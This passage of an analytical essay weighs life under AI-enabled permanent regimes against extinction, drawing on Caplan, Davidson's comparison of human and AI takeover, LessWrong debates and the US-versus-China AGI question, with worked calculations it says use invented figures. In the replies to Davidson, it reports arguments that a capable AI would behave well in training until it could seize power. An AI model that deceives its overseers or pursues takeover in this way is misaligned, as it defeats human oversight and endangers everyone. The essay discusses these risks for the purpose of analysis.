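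People who can't leave have to hope that the regime ends. In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan summarised a chapter on totalitarianism that was later published in 2008. He noted that the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted long. Hitler's fell to foreign armies, and Soviet and Chinese rule became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

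His answer depended on succession, because he thought a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn can destroy their faith in the system. He therefore feared any technology that solved the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. That figure isn't an estimate for a world in which someone already controls a very capable aligned AI.

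Such an AI could remove most of the causes of past collapses:

- **Rulers who don't die.** The medicine that keeps the woman young would do the same for the controllers. One reader of Caplan's post called mortality a mercy because it limits how much evil one person can do.
- **Enforcement without soldiers.** Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders. In Bucharest in 1989 the army changed sides, and Ceaușescu fell. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes police and armies of drones and robots that would follow orders with total loyalty.
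- **Instructions that never change.** Controllers could save a copy of a loyal AI and keep replacing its successors with fresh copies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that digital storage with error correction could preserve even a very detailed set of values, and that a dominant institution built on such AI could pursue them for millions of years.
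- **No rival states.** A world government would have no free neighbours to learn from, compete with or fear.

AI surveillance would also make resistance harder to organise, and rulers could make commitments that they could not undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of two countries that set up an AI to enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both come to regret it. A restrictive code could persist in the same way after everyone, including the people who wrote it, had stopped wanting it.

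### What could still end it

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes this kind of lock-in as not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. In the woman's case, the rest of the world already lives under the code, so the remaining obstacles are the technical problems and the controllers.

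A regime with rivals can't just stop changing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition can push the world in directions almost nobody would have chosen, as it did with the rise of agriculture. He says a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent this. Without any of these, controllers who kept using an old AI because they trusted it would fall behind. To keep up, they would have to train new systems, and each one's aims could drift from theirs.

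Even without rivals, someone or something has to apply old rules to new cases. A marriage code written for human couples doesn't settle whether a woman may marry a digital copy of her late husband. A loyal AI might extend the code in a way its writers would have hated. The economist Robin Hanson has also argued that large systems tend to rot as they age, and that a world government might too.

Succession would become rare but wouldn't disappear. If ten rulers each face Bostrom's figure of 1/1,400 for the yearly risk of death, one of them dies every 140 years on average. The survivors could quarrel over who replaces the dead ruler, or over anything else, and each might control part of the AI.

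Rulers can change their minds too, and Williams's dilemma applies to them. After several centuries a ruler may be bored with ruling, or may have become someone who no longer cares who marries whom. If he can still give the AI new orders, the code will last only as long as he cares about it. He might foresee this and tell the AI to ignore his later self. Whether the woman's regime is permanent could depend on whether he gave that order, and she would have no way to check.

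### A small yearly chance of reform

The following calculation comes from none of these works, and apart from Bostrom's hazard its inputs are invented. It extends the earlier sum about Russell's hope, with the same yearly chance h that the regime ends and the same quality of 1 for each free year. If m is the yearly risk of death, 1/1,400, and q is the quality of a year under the regime, the expected value of a life that begins under it is

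(q + h/m) / (m + h).

The table gives the results in quality-adjusted years for someone who can't leave.

| Quality of a year under the regime | No chance of reform | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −140 | +49 | +758 | +1,297 |
| −1 | −1,400 | −1,056 | +233 | +1,213 |
| −10 | −14,000 | −12,109 | −5,017 | +373 |

Under a mildly bad regime, a small chance of reform is enough to make survival better than death, even if the chance is so small that most subjects would never see reform. Under a regime that torments its subjects, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of reform is far too low to do so.

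Longer lives make the chance of reform more important. If people lived 100,000 years on average, a regime with a quality of −1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reform would be worth about +82,000 instead of −1,056, because most subjects would live to see it end. With no chance of reform, the same regime would be worth −100,000.

The table assumes that the woman knows h, which she wouldn't. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the regime can never end and that it has a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year. At a quality of −1, these two outcomes are worth −1,400 and +1,213, so her expected value is their average, about −93. Averaging the two chances instead, to get 1 in 200, would wrongly give +1,050.

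Change can also be for the worse. Suppose a regime at −1 can give way either to freedom at +1 or to lasting torment at −10. A higher chance of change then helps someone who can't leave only if more than about 82% of changes lead to freedom. Someone who can leave doesn't need odds that good, since she can wait to see which change comes and leave if it is torment.

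## Which kinds of regime the controllers of an aligned AI would impose

Two people can agree on how much life is worth at each grade of severity and still disagree about the woman's offer, because one expects the controllers to impose grade 1 and the other expects grade 4. They have little historical evidence, because no ruler has ever had machines that did all his work and fought all his battles. Both are guessing how people would behave with that power.

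### Rulers who don't need their subjects

Rulers have mostly kept people in servitude to get things from them, such as labour, taxes or soldiers. If an AI supplies all of these, the economic reason for grade 4 disappears. Generosity also becomes almost free. If AI made the world economy 1,000 times larger (an invented figure), a ruler could share as much as the whole world produces today among everyone else and still keep 99.9% for himself. A slight preference for helping people over hurting them would be enough to make him do this, even if he weren't a good man.

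Secure rulers may also behave better than insecure ones. Davidson (2025) points out in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that ruthless people often do bad things to get something, and a world leader with amazing technology has less left to get. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow would gain little by recording dinner conversations, so he might let a grade 3 regime relax into grade 2. Stalin is a difficult case for this view, since his worst purges came in the late 1930s, years after he had beaten his main rivals. But unlike a ruler with an aligned AI, he still depended on generals and policemen who could have turned on him.

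Abundance does much less to soften grade 2, because rulers don't ban blasphemy to save money. A ruler who wants everyone to worship correctly can't grant freedom of religion without giving up the obedience he wants. He might provide plenty of medicine, food and music and still leave the marriage code unchanged. So the hopeful case, if it is right, makes a regime like the woman's more likely than a harsher one, but it doesn't make a free society likely.

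The same machines could also make a regime worse, because a ruler who needs nobody can neglect or kill people without losing anything he depends on. People who fight their way to supreme power are also likely to be more ruthless than average, and some people want dominance for its own sake. A ruler who enjoys other people's fear would still want subjects after robots had taken over the farms, and wealth would give him no reason to stop oppressing them.

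A ruler can also do terrible things without being a sadist. In a discussion of the EA Forum essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of its writers attributed the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which the United States supported, largely to a fanatical anti-communist view of the world as a struggle between good and evil. Someone with such a view might treat most people generously and still think that heretics deserve whatever happens to them.

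### A god-emperor or the paperclips

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence, argues that an AI able to found new sciences by itself would have to search for whatever actions achieve its goals. Its writer thinks such systems will be ruthless unless somebody works out how to prevent it, and expects them to kill everyone. Two commenters disagreed about whether human control would be any better.

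One commenter asked whom the AI would be aligned to. The commenter didn't trust the heads of the AI companies or the government, and wasn't reassured by the idea of giving voters control. The commenter is bisexual, has transgender friends and remembers the 1980s, when the public might well have voted to "cure" such people by rewriting their minds against their will. The commenter would prefer a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips to one that served the sort of powerful people who socialised with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but really wanted nobody to build superintelligence at all.

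The other commenter was more hopeful about human nature. Despite distrusting Sam Altman, they guessed that he would probably produce a very good future as eternal god-emperor, because nothing suggested he was especially vengeful. A ruler could tell his AI to make life better for people and choose among its suggestions. The commenter added that even the most powerful people in history had reason to fear losing power and dying painfully, so their behaviour may not show how a ruler without those fears would act. The commenter was still uneasy, because a sadist in control could make the future worse than death.

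These two seem to disagree more about how common cruelty is among the powerful than about how bad it is. In a separate LessWrong exchange, one person guessed that 99% of people, and about 95% of those in charge of advanced AI projects, have more empathy than sadism, but expected worse of dictatorships. A sceptic replied that sadism and narcissism alone affect very roughly 4% and 6% of people, and estimated that more than half of the population either have such traits or would be corrupted by absolute power. Both sides are guessing, because nobody has a sample of people with such power to check the estimates against.

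A ruler with more empathy than sadism overall could still torment a hated minority, because people can feel great sympathy for their own group and enjoy the suffering of its enemies. The commenter who remembered the 1980s had reason to expect to be in such a minority.

### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

In a rough research note, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked whether it would be worse for a person to take over the world with AI's help than for an AI to take it over for itself. He said he was less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The AI takeover he considered differs somewhat from the one the woman faces, because an AI that took over might keep people alive or create something else of value, while the misaligned AI in her case kills everyone.

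Davidson first compared how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both during their lives, whereas developers can choose what to reward in an AI. They can also watch an AI much more closely than society watches a person, and can monitor some of its thinking. Davidson judged the AI systems of early 2025 to be kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Before considering who would actually seize power, he therefore expected future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human.

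Davidson was unsure this trend would continue. Developers were starting to train AI mostly on tasks such as programming and games, which a computer can score automatically and which reward productivity instead of kindness. An AI shaped mainly by such training might care about using resources well and making constant progress, and might fill the future with activity that has almost no value for people. He still expected some training in decency to have an effect, and thought such an AI would create a good deal of value along with the waste.

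The people and AI systems that would actually take over the world are probably worse than average, so the comparison has to be between them, not between a random person and a random AI. Davidson thought this correction counts more against the AI, because its values are much harder to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that values are normally distributed on a moral scale where higher is better. Human values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those below −2 seize power. The AI is better on average, but an AI that seizes power averages about −3.6, compared with −2.4 for a human who does. If human values also had a standard deviation of 3, a human who seizes power would average about −3.8, slightly worse than the AI.

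Davidson qualified this picture by suggesting that whether an agent seizes power may depend less on its goals than on its willingness to cooperate, obey the law and accept correction, since almost anyone who cared only about results would want control. If so, an AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but would be only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. He also doubted that AI would care about anything very alien, because he expected it to use much the same concepts as people. He still concluded that taking the takeover into account should make people more worried about AI.

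People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson expected those who carry out a human takeover to be self-obsessed and to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. People also torment others out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien values would have neither motive, and developers would try not to reward anything like them.

His last consideration was competence, which he called a very big deal. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely clever, so it would probably avoid disastrous mistakes with threats, binding commitments or dangerous new technologies. A human might make such mistakes, though he conceded that a human who followed an AI's advice could do just as well. Overall, he leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

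Much of this argument doesn't apply to the woman. If the AI kills her, the outcome is worth zero to her however well the AI uses the galaxy afterwards. Her rulers would also have an aligned AI to advise them, so they needn't blunder. But the point about sadism and revenge still applies in full, because a vengeful ruler can make her life worse for her than being killed by an indifferent AI.

### Replies to Davidson

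Several people in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought Davidson's arguments supported the opposite conclusion. One believed, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would probably be better. Another agreed with Davidson only if alignment turns out to be easy, and expected the growing use of training that rewards results to make it hard.

A more basic objection was that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a very capable AI's goals. Whatever its goals, such a system has reason to behave perfectly until it can take over, so a kind AI and one that wants to maximise paperclips would earn the same rewards. Another critic pointed out that networks often learn something other than what their developers wanted. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. These replies weaken the claim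 that AI would be kinder than people, but they are no reason to expect a human ruler to be kinder.

The most useful dispute for the woman was about whether a dictator would want other people around. One commenter thought that, beyond food and shelter, most human desires concern other people. A ruler may want people to love him or cower before him, but he can have neither if everyone else is dead. Like Russell, the commenter preferred almost any bad world to extinction because a bad world could still improve, but made an exception for eternal torture.

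A sceptic replied that past conquerors were sometimes nice because they needed people's help. The sceptic thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, including an AI, he might plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity. A dictator might also come to prefer the company of an AI, which could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human. The sceptic doubted that wealth makes people generous, since people in rich countries keep wanting more and share little of their wealth with strangers.

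That last observation weakens the hopeful case less than it seems to. A ruler who always wants more might refuse to give away a tenth of his wealth however rich he is. But the amount needed to keep everyone comfortable is roughly fixed, so as he grows richer it eventually becomes a tiny share of what he has. The sceptic's other point is harder to answer. A ruler who finds human beings dull would not subject them to grade 5, but he could let them die out, and then the choice between human control and extinction would hardly matter.

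One view is that a tyrant's cruelty would be local. Power-hungry people rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so the parts of the universe the ruler never sees might be quite good. One objection is that many people hold strong and ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a careful power-seeker would send probes to claim distant resources before anyone else could use them. In either case, people on Earth would be within the ruler's reach.

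How strongly power selects for ruthlessness also depends on how people get hold of the AI. One commenter argued that if a company's security is poor, its most capable model will end up with whoever was willing and able to steal it. Members of an elected government or a board of directors would have been selected less strongly for ruthlessness, but still enough to be a concern.

### "Alignment to Evil"

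A government might also take control of an AI that somebody else had built with good intentions. In *Alignment to Evil* (2026), Tetraspace argues that this is a likely way for a project to lose its commitment to the common good. An authoritarian who understands what superintelligence can do will want to control whoever is building it, and he can use his army and police to do so. Slowing down research wouldn't solve the problem, because governments would set the terms of any pause and could capture the project that followed it.

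The tyrants who could keep an aligned AI would tend to be the ones who can take advice, because aligning a superintelligence requires engineers to report bad news and leaders to listen. A leader who fires the people who report it ends up with a misaligned AI that kills everyone, including him. Not every tyrant would fail this way. Tetraspace noted that Stalin, who promoted the crank biologist Trofim Lysenko and fired geneticists, also hired competent nuclear physicists and got his atomic bomb. The need to take advice may rule out the most paranoid tyrants, but it doesn't rule out cruel ones.

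People who want humanity to survive could make this outcome more likely. If they refuse to work for the authoritarian, he will hire someone less able, who may get everybody killed. So they stay, do careful work and hand him the world. Tetraspace saw no comfortable way out of this. She considered whether she would rather see the world end than risk such a dystopia, and remarked that she had been startled to learn that a tenth of people claim to want to create a hell with eternal suffering. (Some people give outrageous answers to surveys for fun, so the true share may be much lower.)

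In the end she declined to choose extinction because that would decide the fate of a great many people, and she thought the decision didn't have to be made yet. Stopping dangerous research would require China's agreement, and insisting on a future without authoritarians would drive China away while the danger of extinction remained. She proposed preventing the deaths first and opposing the tyrants separately. That is sensible if there is still time to oppose the tyrants after extinction is prevented, but there may not be if people prevent it by building an aligned AI for a tyrant.

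### An AI future led by the Chinese Communist Party

The argument about regimes is most concrete when it concerns China. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, argued that democracies rather than authoritarian regimes must lead in AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it competes with Chinese companies, but many people with no such interest agree.

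Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that January in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools he thought autocrats could use against their own citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises on strategy. With the first two, a grade 3 regime would need few resources to run. The third could produce contentment that makes a regime look better than it is.

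Besides China, Amodei counted AI companies themselves as a further tier of risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wanted democracies to use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he feared too few people would have their "fingers on the button". The Decoder replied that his own products could strengthen autocracy at home, because Anthropic supplies Claude through Palantir, a data company whose software helps American immigration officers track down migrants.

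*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls Amodei's reasoning strange. He had conceded that the people most likely to suffer from the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression were the Chinese themselves, and the essay questions why repression in China should justify building new American weapons. This objection is fair while China rules only China, but it would not hold if AI let one country rule everyone.

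In the 2025 LessWrong thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a user called Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asked why he should prefer that the US government (USG), rather than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), control AI that matches human abilities (AGI). Commenters who preferred American control cited America's courts, free press, elections and larger community of AI safety researchers, as well as China's repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. One of them considered elections most important, because voters who had lost their jobs to AI could force a change of course before anything became permanent.

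Others thought the party more likely to share the wealth, since most of the gains from American growth had gone to the rich. The reply was that Xi Jinping, China's leader, opposes what he calls welfarism, bans entertainments he considers decadent and tells young people that hardship builds character. If that description is fair, a future under him might be rich, fairly equal and rather strict, much like the woman's regime. It might be grade 2 for most of the population but could be far worse for Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people whom the party has detained in large numbers in Xinjiang.

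*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, made the fullest case for indifference. Its author, a citizen of an American ally, argued that a party obsessed with keeping power has a selfish reason to stop a misaligned AI from taking it. As evidence that China would slow down, the author cited its refusal of advanced Nvidia chips and court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. In 2025, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Even with $56 billion of Chinese government money, the highest figure the author could find, China spent far less.

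The evidence on caution is mixed. China may have refused the chips because it wants its own chip industry, and the author admitted that officials inside Chinese companies might hide problems to avoid trouble, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. An American employee who found a dangerous fault could tell the public, while a Chinese employee would have to tell the party privately and hope that it listened.

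The author slightly preferred the United States when comparing how each country would use an AI that obeyed it, but expected an oligarchy there and wrote that "a less bad hell is less bad, but it's still hell." One reader was surprised by how little the post said about the party using AI to enforce loyalty, and the author conceded that the post had been vague about this. Another reader thought that a future American administration would probably be better than the present one, and said they would trust the heads of AI companies more than the party. The author answered that the government would take over the companies before they got that far.

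Elections are the best reason to expect a milder regime from America, but they help only if they continue after the AI arrives. One commenter on the post said that whoever holds office then could use the AI to stay there, and that people who win the presidency tend to want power. America's advantage is therefore temporary, and its size depends on how many elections take place before lock-in.

The two halves of the June post can also support opposite conclusions. Suppose a Chinese lead would cut the risk of extinction from 40% to 20% (invented figures, and generous to the post). A person who judged only by her own welfare should then prefer a Chinese lead as long as life under it would be at least three quarters as good as life under an American one. A Han Chinese engineer could easily think it would be, but a Uyghur or a Taiwanese journalist would have good reason not to.

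### A lottery over regimes

This example extends the earlier calculation about a small chance of torment. It isn't taken from any of these writers, and its values are invented. Suppose that an aligned AI will bring either a tolerable regime, worth +0.3 for each year of life, or a terrible one, worth −1. Both are permanent, nobody can leave, and people live equally long under either. If the terrible regime has probability p, a year of life is worth 0.3 × (1 − p) − p on average. Extinction is preferable if this average is below zero, which happens when p exceeds 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. If the terrible regime is worth −10 a year, the threshold falls to about 3%.

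The table shows how likely the terrible regime can be before the lottery becomes worse than extinction. In the last column, people can end their lives after five years under the terrible regime, and they live for 1,400 years under the tolerable one.

| A year under the terrible regime | Tolerable year +0.3, no exit | Tolerable year +0.8, no exit | Tolerable year +0.3, exit after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
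| −1 | 23% | 44% | 99% |
| −10 | 3% | 7% | 89% |
| −100 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 46% |

Being able to exit changes the answer more than anything a forecaster is likely to learn about the rulers' characters. The possibility of reform helps less. If either regime had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of giving way to freedom, valued at +1, the limit on the probability of a terrible regime, valued at −10, would rise from 3% to about 16.5%.

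The LessWrong optimist thought that 95% of AI leaders have more empathy than sadism, which leaves 5% who don't. If all of that 5% would impose the terrible regime, someone with no way out should accept the lottery at a value of −1 and refuse it at −10. The sceptic put the share of unfit people above half. If they would all impose that regime too, the same person should refuse at both values.

Most of them probably wouldn't be cruel to everyone, though. If the 5% would each torment one person in a hundred, the woman's own chance of torment is 0.05%, far below the 3% limit. Her choice should turn on her own chance of ending up in the terrible state, which depends on who she is as well as on who rules. Under the same ruler, a devout member of the majority might face a 1% chance, and a member of the minority the ruler wants to cure might face 20%. If that state is valued at −10 a year and has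 no exit, the first should accept and the second should refuse, even if they agree about the ruler and the value of every grade.
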